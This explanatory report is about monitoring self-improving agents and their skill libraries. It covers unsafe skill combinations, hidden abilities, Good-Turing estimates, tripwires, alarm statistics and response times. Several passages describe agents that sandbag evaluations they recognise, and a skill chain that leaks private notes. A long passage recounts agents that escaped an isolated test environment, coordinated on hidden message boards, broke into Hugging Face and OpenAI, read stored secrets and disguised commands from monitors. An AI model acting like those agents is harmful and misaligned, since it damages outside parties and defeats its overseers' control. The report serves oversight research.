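The triple is also a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any one of its skills makes it safe. Spera classifies recognising such sets as computationally hard (coNP-complete). By the paper's definition, though, the overseer only has to compute the closure once for the set and once more with each member removed, which is quick. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets in a large library can take very long, since their number can grow exponentially.

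An overseer could have used the planner's rules to spot the danger before the agent wrote `add_contact`. At that point, rule 3 lacked only one ingredient, an outsider in the address book. Spera calls the set of such single missing ingredients the near-miss frontier and uses it to find capabilities that an agent can safely acquire. An overseer can use the same calculation to list the capabilities the agent mustn't acquire, then set a tripwire for any new skill that would supply one. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows how to update the results without a full recalculation, so that the amount of computation depends on the number of changes rather than the number of capabilities.

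Suppose the company now changes `add_contact` so that it empties the workspace and ends the agent's access to the notes for the rest of the session. The agent loses its summary if it summarises the notes before adding the contact, and it can't read the notes if it adds the contact first. The full search therefore finds no route to the leak, but the quick version still reports one because it ignores both removals. The overseer could run the quick version on every update and the full search only when the quick version reports a route.

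### Testing what the agent loads together

The overseer can also narrow the choice by testing only skills that the agent loads together. An agent that retrieves five skills for a task, as Voyager does, can combine two or more of them in 26 ways, few enough to test in a sandbox. If she logs which skills the agent loads together, she can also estimate *a* in Xie and colleagues' formula, and the sandbox tests help her estimate *q*.

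A reviewer who waits for the agent to load a set of skills has almost no lead time, since the agent is about to use them. She can get earlier warning by running only the retrieval step on a list of likely tasks whenever the skill library changes, to see which new sets the agent would load. This takes little compute because no skill has to run. She should also include in each set any stored functions that its skills call.

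Retrieval logs will miss combinations spread across several tasks. On Monday the agent might save a summary of private notes in a shared folder, and on Thursday, in a new session, send the folder's contents to a client. No set retrieved on either day contains both skills. In the episodes in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, harm also carried over from one session to another, through the library itself. The method saves no work with systems such as EvoSkill, which give the agent every active skill at once.

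### Combinations that nobody has practised

There is fairly good evidence that language models can combine skills in ways they have not seen before, which is a reason for an overseer to look beyond familiar combinations. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gave models a random topic and a random set of k language skills, and asked for a few sentences on the topic that showed all of the skills. One task asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical argument.

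Most models struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The test had 101 skills and 100 topics, which allow about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and one topic. Yu and colleagues used how rarely the skills and topics appear in ordinary text to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination absent from its training data. They couldn't check this directly because OpenAI hasn't published the data.

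Arora and Goyal offer an explanation in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that understanding any piece of text requires a small, random set of basic skills, and that a model's errors fall with scale at the rate researchers have measured. Under these assumptions, a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills. Yu and colleagues summarise the result as a rule of thumb that a model ten times larger can handle combinations of about twice as many skills.

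A count supports part of the argument. There are about 416 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000 basic ones, far more than a training set could illustrate. A model that handled even a tenth of these combinations would have to handle many it had never seen.

Writing a sentence with five rhetorical features is very different from carrying out an attack with five programs, and GPT-4 is an old model. The design still suggests a test for stored skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained models on texts that combined one to three skills, then tested them on combinations of two to five, including skills left out of the training. An overseer could note which skills her agent has already used together, then give it harmless tasks that require larger or unfamiliar combinations. If the agent succeeds, she has no reason to assume a combination is safe just because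 the agent hasn't used it before.

### The link that isn't in the library

A planner that checks every combination of stored skills may still miss a danger, because the model using the skills has abilities of its own. In the office example, `book_room` lets the agent type a title for each booking, and a screen at the entrance shows the titles to visitors. The agent could read the summary of the private notes and type it as a title. No stored skill copies text from the workspace into a booking, but any language model can do that. The overseer's three rules omit this route because she thought `book_room` was irrelevant.

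In a planner's terms, the model is an extra skill that is always loaded and whose preconditions and effects nobody has written down. It can convert one file format to another, write a short program to connect two tools, or guess a likely address. A rule may therefore need three ingredients when only two are in the library. The third is in the model's weights, so reading the library won't reveal it.

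One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows how little a stored skill may matter. They asked six models to download a script and run it, and varied only the skills described in the prompt. With no skills at all, the models agreed in 17 of 18 trials. With a pair that SkillReact had flagged for exactly this danger they agreed in 11, and with an unrelated pair in 12. (The models only wrote replies, as they had no tools to run anything.)

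This seems to contradict SCR-Bench, where combining skills made a large difference. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' request already spelled out the whole harmful act, so the skills had nothing to add. In SCR-Bench, one skill supplied something the model lacked, such as a target or an endorsement. If this is right, the stored skills most worth checking in combination are those that supply information, access or approval the model couldn't produce alone.

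An overseer can account for the model's contribution by assuming the worst case, that it can carry any text it has read into anything it writes. She then has to treat every skill that reads private data as connected to every skill whose output an outsider might see, including `book_room`. Much like the label check, this produces many false alarms. She could avoid investigating each one by never letting the agent load both kinds of skill in the same session, and by clearing its memory and workspace between sessions. But the agent could not then do some legitimate work, such as sending a client a summary of the notes from their own meeting.

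## Estimating what the record does not show

The `book_room` leak relied on an ability in the model's weights, one of several things an overseer can't find by reading the record. These omissions fall into four groups, and she has to look for each in a different way.

| What is missing | Why it is missing | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities the agent never tried | Nothing led it to attempt such a task | Give it new tasks |
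| Failed attempts | The system stores only results that pass its check | Log every attempt and rerun old failures |
| Deleted or replaced items | A higher-scoring item took the place, or the store was full | Keep snapshots and a log of deletions |
| Abilities in the model's weights | The model can manage without a stored skill | Test the agent with an empty library |

Better record-keeping deals with the second and third groups. For example, it would preserve the password-trying script that lost its cell in the bug-fixing grid and the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine discards. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal for "experience graphs", which would store an agent's failed branches and repairs for later searching. No log can supply the first and fourth groups, because an ability that the agent has never used leaves no trace.

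### Voyager without its library

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager, the Minecraft agent, with its skill library switched off. It still made iron tools in all three open-ended runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting, taking 29 rounds on average, against 21 with the library. It made stone tools slightly sooner without the library (9 rounds against 11). Diamond tools were the only kind that the full system made and the version without a library did not, and the full system made them in one run out of three.

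GPT-4 can make diamond tools without stored skills, though someone who read the logs of those runs might conclude otherwise. In the test of four unfamiliar tasks described earlier, which asked for a diamond pickaxe directly, the version without a library made one in two of three attempts. It presumably could have done so during the open-ended runs too, but it spent its rounds on other things.

The researchers then gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that breaks a goal into subgoals and works through them. Their version of AutoGPT also used GPT-4. Without the library, it failed all twelve attempts at the same four tasks. With the library, it made a compass in two attempts out of three, a diamond pickaxe in one and a golden sword in one, but it never filled a bucket with lava.

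The same library made Voyager faster and let AutoGPT succeed at tasks it had never completed without it. An overseer who had judged the library only by its effect on Voyager would have concluded that it only saved time. The ability to make a compass depended on the model, the surrounding software and the stored skills together, so an overseer can't assign a fixed level of danger to a library by itself.

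A stronger model could make an old skill library dangerous without adding anything to it. Suppose a SKILL.md file contains the instruction "find a way to log in to the next machine and repeat". A reader might reasonably dismiss this instruction if the agent runs on a weak model that can't carry it out. A model that is good at breaking into computers could follow it across an entire network.

Both agents in this comparison by Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, so it didn't test the effect of changing the model. SCR-Bench comes closer to testing that. Given the same pairs of skills, one model completed the harmful chain in over 90% of attempts and another never did.

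Three attempts per task is a very small sample. An agent that succeeds 63% of the time will fail all three attempts about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 3 is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An overseer needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. The evidence that the library improved AutoGPT is a little stronger. If the library made no difference and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that all four successes came from attempts that used it.

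### Skills that move into the model

Voyager's model never changed, so anything the agent learned had to be in its library or its other stored text. Several systems from 2026 also train the model by reinforcement learning while it uses the library. The model attempts a task several times, and training adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely.

The adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success counts as (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure as about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. If a stored skill helped with those successes, training can encode part of that skill in the model's weights.

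In *Skill1*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in this way on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. For each task, the model searches the library, chooses a skill, attempts the task, and then writes a new skill based on what happened. The new skill enters the library only if the attempt succeeded. The library started empty, held 3,899 skills after 60 training steps, and had reached its limit of 5,000 by step 100.

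Once the library is full, an overseer can learn nothing from its size, because each new skill replaces an old one. The system removes the skill with the lowest value of U × log(n), where U is a running average of success on tasks for which the skill came up in the search, and n is the number of times the model has chosen it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a skill chosen once scores zero even if it worked perfectly, while a skill with a U of only 0.5 that was chosen 20 times scores about 1.5. A powerful but rarely needed skill, which is the kind an overseer would most want to read, could therefore be among the first removed.

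The fully trained agent succeeded at 97.5% of the tasks. A version trained without any library reached 80.9%, and the untrained model 14.8%. Training without a library was thus enough for about four fifths of the improvement. (The researchers trained the version without a library separately, so its score doesn't show how the full agent would do if someone deleted its skills.)

A library can also stabilize while training continues. *SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maintain its own library. After each task, the model must propose a new skill, update an old one, or leave the library unchanged. The system runs four related tasks with and without each proposed change, and rewards the model for changes that lead to more successes or fewer steps. One skill had the agent put food in a microwave before heating it, although heating worked only while the agent was holding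 the food. The corrected skill saved six steps on a later task.

Early in training, the model changed the library after 18.8% of tasks. By the end, it changed it after only 2.3%, and the library had grown from 58 skills to 118. An overseer who measured learning by these edits would have seen the rate fall to about an eighth while training was still changing the weights.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the trained model's skill library with the original one. Its success rate fell from 98.7% to 98.4% on ALFWorld and rose from 82.0% to 84.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The skills added during training seem to have contributed almost nothing by then, although the agent could still write new ones during the test, which may have made up for some of the loss.

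The original skills still mattered. The trained model succeeded at 85.2% of WebShop tasks with its full original library, but at 65.6% with an empty library that it couldn't add to. When it started with an empty library but could write new skills, it reached 71.9%. So deleting this agent's library would have reduced its ability without removing it, and the agent would have regained part of the loss by writing new skills.

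A skill library can shrink to nothing as an agent improves. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) started training with six skill files, cut the limit to three, and finally removed them all. Every ten steps, it compared the model's success with and without each file on a matching set of tasks, and dropped files that no longer helped. The finished model succeeded at 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills and 86.3% with the skills restored. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts with and without skills inside each training update. It reports results 5.5% better on ALFWorld and 4.4% better on WebShop than the best earlier method of this kind, again with no skills available in the test.

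Models don't always absorb the skills they train with. In two variants of the SKILL0 experiment, the researchers kept the skill limit at six throughout, and success fell by 12 to 13 percentage points when they removed the skills. So two agents could have identical libraries even though only one still depends on its library. Chen and colleagues also relay a finding that models can carry out some procedures that they can't learn by fine-tuning on worked examples. Such skills would have to stay outside the weights, where people can read them.

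An overseer can estimate how much an agent depends on a skill by measuring its success with and without the skill, as in SKILL0. A difference near zero can mean either that the agent can't yet use the skill or that it no longer needs it. In SKILL0, the difference was small at first, grew as the model learned to use the skills, and shrank as it learned to do without them. The overseer can tell these cases apart by the score without the skill, which is low if the agent can't yet use the skill and high if it no longer needs it.

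She should therefore log every training run as a change to the agent, and test the agent with an empty library before and after it. If the score on that test rises while the agent's library stays the same, the ability is growing in the weights. Some agents will need these tests even when no training is scheduled. Chen and colleagues describe systems that update their weights during use, including some with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the weights.

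All these experiments used small models, with about three to seven billion weights, on housework, shopping and question answering. They show that a library can stop growing, or disappear, while an agent gets better, but not how often this happens with larger models or with dangerous abilities.

### Having one model question another

Testing with an empty library works only for abilities that the overseer has thought to test. For the others, she could ask a second model to invent the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system that does this. It calls the model that sets the tasks the "scientist" and the model that attempts them the "subject", and one model can play both parts. It works as follows:

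1. Start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. Show the scientist a random sample from the archive and ask for an interestingly new family of tasks. The scientist writes the instructions and a scoring method as Python code, checks them for errors, and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. Compare the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it if the scientist doesn't judge it interestingly new.
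4. Have the subject attempt the task several times, reasoning step by step. Code scores tasks with one right answer, and a language model judges the rest.
5. Store the task as a discovered capability if the subject consistently solves it, or as a failure if it consistently doesn't.

This open-ended search produces facts about a model. With GPT-4o in both parts, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about 10 cents to create. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

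People who checked the results considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes found, and 1 is perfect). The automatic scores were slightly too high, and they agreed less with human verdicts on tasks that people rated very difficult. This weaker agreement is a drawback for early warning, because many of the abilities an overseer fears will involve difficult tasks.

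The choice of scientist greatly affected the results. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist setting tasks for GPT-4o, the system found 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including areas that GPT-4o had never proposed for itself. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist had produced much the same collection each time. An overseer would have been wrong to take that consistency as a sign of completeness, because all the runs shared one scientist's blind spots. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

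After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks GPT-4o proposed were still interestingly new, so the search had not run out of things to discover about the model.

For an open-ended agent, an overseer could make three changes to the method. She would give the subject its current skill library and tools, because the model can do less without them. She would add the precursors from her watchlist to the starting archive, so that the scientist explores tasks related to them as well as puzzles and poems. She would also run the tasks in a sealed environment that allows many steps. Lu and colleagues tested only single written answers and instructed the scientist to avoid the internet and the file system, so their experiment couldn't have found an ability to take over a machine. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) generates tasks with similar prompts and adjusts new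 tasks based on how difficult earlier ones were.

### Counting the kinds seen once

An overseer would also like to know how much remains to be found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. There are probably many more species to find if most of those in the sample have been seen only once. If nearly all have been seen repeatedly, the next animal sighted will probably belong to a species already on the list.

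The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War. If a sample contains n items, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next item is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose an agent has written 1,000 skills. The overseer sorts them into kinds, such as "reads a spreadsheet" or "restarts a server", and finds 40 kinds with only one skill each. The chance that the next skill belongs to a new kind is about 40 / 1,000, or 4%.

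This works because each skill in the library can be treated as if it were the next one added after the other 999. For 40 of the 1,000 skills, the other 999 include none of the same kind, so about 4% would have been new kinds. The next skill should be much like the ones already there, so its chance of being a new kind should also be about 4%.

At that rate, she should expect about four new kinds in the next 100 skills, and there is a 64% chance of at least one in the next 25. The number of kinds still unseen is harder to estimate, because the 4% might consist of a few fairly common kinds or thousands of very rare ones. The formula also doesn't account for how dangerous each kind is. The agent may have found the common, harmless kinds first, in which case the unseen ones could be more dangerous than average.

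The estimate depends heavily on how she sorts the skills. Broad kinds such as "anything to do with files" might give two singletons and an estimate of 0.2%, while counting every difference in purpose as a separate kind might give 400 singletons and an estimate of 40%. Neither figure is wrong, but she can only compare estimates that use the same sorting, so she should settle her definitions before the first snapshot.

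Software testers already use this estimate with fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. When a fuzzer stops finding anything, the tester wants to know how safe the tested program is. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats each behaviour of that program, such as a path through its code, as a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input finds a new species then measures the residual risk, and one minus that chance measures how far the tester can trust the fuzzing run.

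An overseer would do better to count singletons (kinds of skill seen only once) than to use the more obvious measure, the gap between an agent's last two new kinds of skill. *STADS* reports that estimates based on how many inputs a fuzzer needed to find its latest new path change by orders of magnitude within seconds. Estimates based on the gap between new skills would be unstable in the same way.

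*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) estimates the probability that an attacker finds a flaw the tester missed, but only for attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. Similarly, an estimate from an agent's library covers the same agent searching in the same way. It wouldn't cover someone who copied the library and used it with a better model.

### When the search changes as it learns

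The estimate assumes that items are drawn independently from a fixed source. An open-ended search violates both assumptions because it builds new items from old ones and changes its tasks as it improves.

Suppose the first 900 skills are all about handling files, and nine kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next skill is of a new kind is 9 / 900, or 1%. The agent then starts setting itself tasks about networks, and 30 of the next 100 skills are of new kinds, rather than the one or so expected from the estimate. The estimate was a fair measure of how thoroughly the agent had explored files, but it gave no indication of when the agent would move on to something else.

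The rules for storing items can instead make the estimate too high. OMNI-EPIC, the system that invents exercises for a simulated robot, rejects tasks that resemble earlier ones, so almost every kind of task appears only once in its archive. The estimate would then be close to 100% even if little remained to be found. A library that merges similar skills has the same problem. The overseer should count every attempt in the log, including those the system rejected as duplicates.

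The estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed source, and an analyst can come close to that by freezing the agent. She takes one snapshot, asks the agent to propose 1,000 tasks from exactly that state, and stores none of them, so that no proposal influences the next. If 40 kinds of task appear exactly once, about 4% (40 out of 1,000) of what the frozen agent would propose next is of a kind she hasn't seen. The figure applies only to that snapshot, so she would repeat the exercise for each new one. A jump from 4% to 15% would be a reason to read the latest proposals more closely, even if none of them looked dangerous.

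She can also check the estimate against the skills that come next. If she expects four new kinds in the next 100 skills and finds 30, the search has probably changed direction, and she shouldn't rely on the old estimate.

### Testing the old library with the new model

Whenever someone changes the model, the overseer should test the whole library again. It isn't enough to test the new model alone and rely on earlier results for the library, as these invented figures show. The test is a simulated break-in that the agent has never seen, with 30 attempts in each condition.

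| | Empty library | Full library |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| New model | 3 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The old model with the full library was nearly harmless, and so is the new model on its own. Adding the two results would suggest about four successes in 30, but the new model with the old library succeeds in 21. Evaluators can discover this only by testing the two together.

SkillMaster reports a rough real example. Two trained models started with the same original skill library. One succeeded at 75.8% of WebShop tasks, while the other, which had also learned to manage skills, succeeded at 84.7%. The comparison isn't clean, because only the second model could edit its library during the test.

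An agent also needs a new test when it gets new tools or permissions, or a better way of searching its library, which can find skills that earlier searches missed. When Shi and colleagues trained a version of Skill1 without its learned method of choosing skills, success on ALFWorld was 91.8%, compared with 97.5% for the full version.

In a full test, the overseer runs the agent on her held-out dangerous tasks with the whole library available. She also reruns items, such as failed tasks and discarded skills, that earlier readers dismissed because they didn't work, since they may work now. These reruns are easy to forget because the items have already passed an inspection.

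### Weak tests and recognised tests

All these tests can underestimate an agent, most simply because the tester fails to bring out its full ability. Evaluators call the effort to bring it out elicitation. Shi and colleagues list ALFWorld results for one model under several methods, with its weights unchanged. The model succeeded at 14.8% of tasks when just asked to do them, 31.2% when prompted to reason between actions, and 42.7% when it could also reflect on its failures in writing.

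More elaborate support doesn't always help. On WebShop, the same model succeeded at 7.8% of tasks when simply asked and at 2.0% with one of the memory systems. An overseer should therefore try several set-ups and treat the best result as a lower limit on what the agent can do.

Training raised the same model's score on ALFWorld far beyond what prompting achieved. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers are still working out how much such training brings out abilities the model already had and how much it adds new ones. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, a low score before training is poor evidence that an ability is absent. For the most serious dangers, the overseer could briefly train a copy of the model on harmless versions of the task and see how quickly it improves.

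An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test has one less obstacle to deliberately failing it, though it may not do so.

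An open-ended agent works through a stream of tasks that it sets for itself, so its overseer can disguise a test by writing it in the same format and adding it to the stream. Invented puzzles like those from Automated Capability Discovery would probably be easier to recognise as tests, since they look little like the agent's ordinary work.

An evaluator can also compare test results with the agent's skill library. If a stored program breaks into a locked machine whenever she runs it, that is evidence of an ability, even if the agent does badly when she asks it to break in. If the agent fails a test that one of its stored skills would pass, she should investigate the test before trusting the result.

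## Setting the alarm and deciding what happens when it sounds

An overseer who reads the record and tests the agent will collect many more findings than she can act on, so she has to decide beforehand which ones require action and who will take it. Otherwise, staff may see a warning and not act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Two weeks earlier, staff investigating an alert had found suspicious activity by the same agents but let the run continue.

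### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs a signal to measure, a threshold, a schedule for checking the signal, a person responsible and a response. The earlier watchlist gave signals and thresholds. The table completes three of the watchlist's entries with invented details.

| Signal | Threshold | When to read | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill gets into a test machine without a password | One success, confirmed by a second run | Before the agent can load the skill | Engineer on duty | Quarantine the skill and freeze the library |
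| Self-set tasks about entering other machines | A running total above 5 (explained below) | Every week | Head of safety | Query the tasks, and freeze the library if nobody can explain them |
| Steps completed in a simulated takeover | A third of the steps, in the best of ten attempts | Every 500 new skills | Head of safety | Stop the run |

The response should go ahead unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody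 answers the page.

### Why most alarms will be false

Dangerous skills are probably rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 skills a week and one of them is dangerous. The check catches 95% of dangerous skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.) If p is the share of skills that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

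share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In an average week the check flags 0.95 dangerous skills and about 100 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of the skills it flags are dangerous. A reader who opened fifty flagged skills and found nothing wrong might reasonably stop opening them.

A second stage of review helps a great deal. Suppose a person reads each flagged skill and runs it in a sandbox. Assume she recognises 90% of the dangerous skills she sees and clears 98% of the harmless ones.

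| | Dangerous skills per week | Harmless skills per week | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | 1 | 9,999 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Upheld by the second stage | 0.855 | 2 | 30% |

She now raises about three alarms a week, and nearly one in three is correct. But the two stages together miss 14.5% of dangerous skills, compared with 5% for the first stage alone. The second stage also takes about 34 hours a week, at 20 minutes per flagged skill.

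The 30% figure depends on the second stage clearing flagged harmless skills as easily as any other harmless skills. But the same skills may confuse both stages. A legitimate tool for network administrators looks like an attack tool to a pattern-matching program, and it may look like one to a tired reader too. If the reader wrongly upheld 20% of the flagged harmless skills, only 4% of her alarms would be right. The share would also fall to 4% if she kept her original accuracy but the agent wrote a dangerous skill only once every ten weeks.

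OpenAI's monitoring also works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Its August account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how many of the alarms are correct.

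### Sudden and gradual rises

An alarm on single items can miss a slow change in which no item is remarkable. For that, an overseer can use a cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It adds up small excesses over the normal level until they become too large to ignore:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here x_t is the count in week t, μ is the normal count, and k is a small allowance for chance variation. The total S starts at zero and never falls below it, so quiet weeks can't offset a later rise.

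Suppose an agent normally sets itself four tasks a week that involve entering other machines, and the overseer chooses k = 1 and h = 5. Each week she adds that week's count of these tasks to the running total and subtracts five.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

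The cumulative test sounds the alarm in week 8. An alarm set at ten tasks in one week would not have sounded at any point. However, it would raise fewer false alarms if the counts vary at random around four, about one every 123 weeks compared with one every 67 for the cumulative test.

She needs both the cumulative test, which suits a gradual rise, and the single-item alarm, which suits a sudden one. If the agent saves one skill that can break into almost any machine, the weekly count might go from four to five and the running total wouldn't change.

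The normal level, μ, is hard to define for an open-ended system because the subjects it works on change over time. If the overseer keeps μ at its original value, the alarm may sound whenever the agent takes up a new subject. If she recalculates μ from recent weeks, a slow enough rise will be absorbed into μ and never trigger the alarm. A reasonable compromise is to keep μ fixed for the few subjects she fears most and recalculate it for the rest.

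What she counts matters too. After the July incident, OpenAI went back through the reasoning that one of its models had written during training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply. A test on the total would have found nothing. (OpenAI measured these trends only afterwards, so they don't show that anybody would have recognised them at the time.)

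Trend alarms also assume that abilities grow fairly smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's version of this assumption, which is that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The paper doesn't assume any limit on progress per month, since AI may speed up the research. An overseer who accepts this should schedule some readings by how much the agent has done, as in the table's "every 500 new skills", because a fast agent can do a year's exploring in a week. But the assumption covers only general capability, and a library can change abruptly in a narrow area, as when the office assistant's `add_contact` skill completed a leak in a single step.

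### How soon somebody has to read

However accurate an alarm is, it helps only if

lead time > reading delay + decision time + time to stop,

where the lead time runs from the moment the sign enters the record.

Suppose a sign appears 48 hours before the agent can use a dangerous ability. Reading the day's flagged skills takes 5 hours, deciding what to do takes 12 and stopping the agent takes 1. With daily reading, the overseer would stop the agent at most 24 + 5 + 12 + 1 = 42 hours after the sign appeared, leaving at least 6 hours to spare. With weekly reading, even if it still took only 5 hours, the overseer would be in time only if the sign appeared in the last 30 of the week's 168 hours, an 18% chance.

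False alarms also use up lead time. If a reader leaves the week's 101 flagged skills until Friday and reads them in random order, she will on average reach the dangerous one after about 17 hours of work, or two full days. She would reach it sooner if she sorted the queue by risk.

POET took about 21 hours on average to solve its hardest obstacle courses after creating them. If reading, deciding and stopping again took 18 hours, an overseer would have to start reading such a course within three hours of its creation. At speeds like this, it is better to hold each new skill outside the library until it passes the first check. Most skills would wait only for an automated check, and the flagged 1% would wait for a person. The model that wrote a skill could still do the same thing from scratch, so holding the file only delays its reuse.

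OpenAI's targets are much shorter than the times in the example. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, then give people another 30 minutes to decide. For research work, it has built a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The total is about an hour, if everything works and the monitors notice the activity promptly.

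### An alert that nobody acted on

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents could download software packages from a store called Artifactory, and some began leaving notes for one another there. They later used flaws in the store to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

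| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | They scanned the internal network | After an alert, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run needn't stop |
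| 5 July | Their heavy use had put the store out of action | Responders found the break-in, took the store offline and closed some routes |
| 8 July | They built a new message board out of folder names | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19 July | They broke into OpenAI's own systems | After an alert at 12:03 UTC, responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
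| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

By then Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had announced the intrusion, which the company detected largely with its own AI. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports over 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. A person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need about 194 hours to skim them all, so software would have had to sort them first.

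About 60 hours passed between the first message on the new board and the first leak from Hugging Face's servers, so someone who read the board daily could have stopped the agents, but a weekly reader would probably have been too late. The first leak came only 19 hours after an agent posted working Hugging Face logins to the board.

The agents also did damage while people were deciding how to respond. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An overseer should therefore store the credentials for her alarm where agents can't reach them even after a break-in.

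Agents left techniques on the message board in readable form, including full instructions for breaking into one outside system, and other agents copied and reused them. For an overseer, this is much the same problem as a shared skill library, even though nobody had designed the board as a record and the agents were working on set tests, not inventing their own tasks.

The failed response is also relevant to open-ended agents. The June alarm was correct, but it had a plausible innocent explanation, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. No fixed rule required staff to stop the run if supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. The people who had seen the board in May weren't those who would have had to act, and OpenAI says that in early July the leaders of its incident response still didn't understand the board's significance. An overseer can address each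 of these failures with a tripwire that specifies the warning sign, who must act on it and what they must do. But this is only one case, known because it ended badly, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed.

The two reports seem to differ on how trustworthy the logs are. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

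### Five responses and their drawbacks

The mildest response is a query, in which the overseer asks the agent's developers, or the agent itself, why an item exists. This interrupts nothing, so she can do it for almost every alarm. But the agent keeps running while she waits, and the answer may be wrong or merely plausible. The staff who investigated on 27 June got a correct answer but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

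Next, she can quarantine the item by moving it where the agent can't load it. SafeEvolve-UP, the variant of the skill-repair tool in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that is designed to preserve useful steps, does this in stages. It first makes a suspect skill less likely to appear in searches, then places it in a quarantine that people can reverse, and only then retires it. Other skills that call the missing one may stop working.

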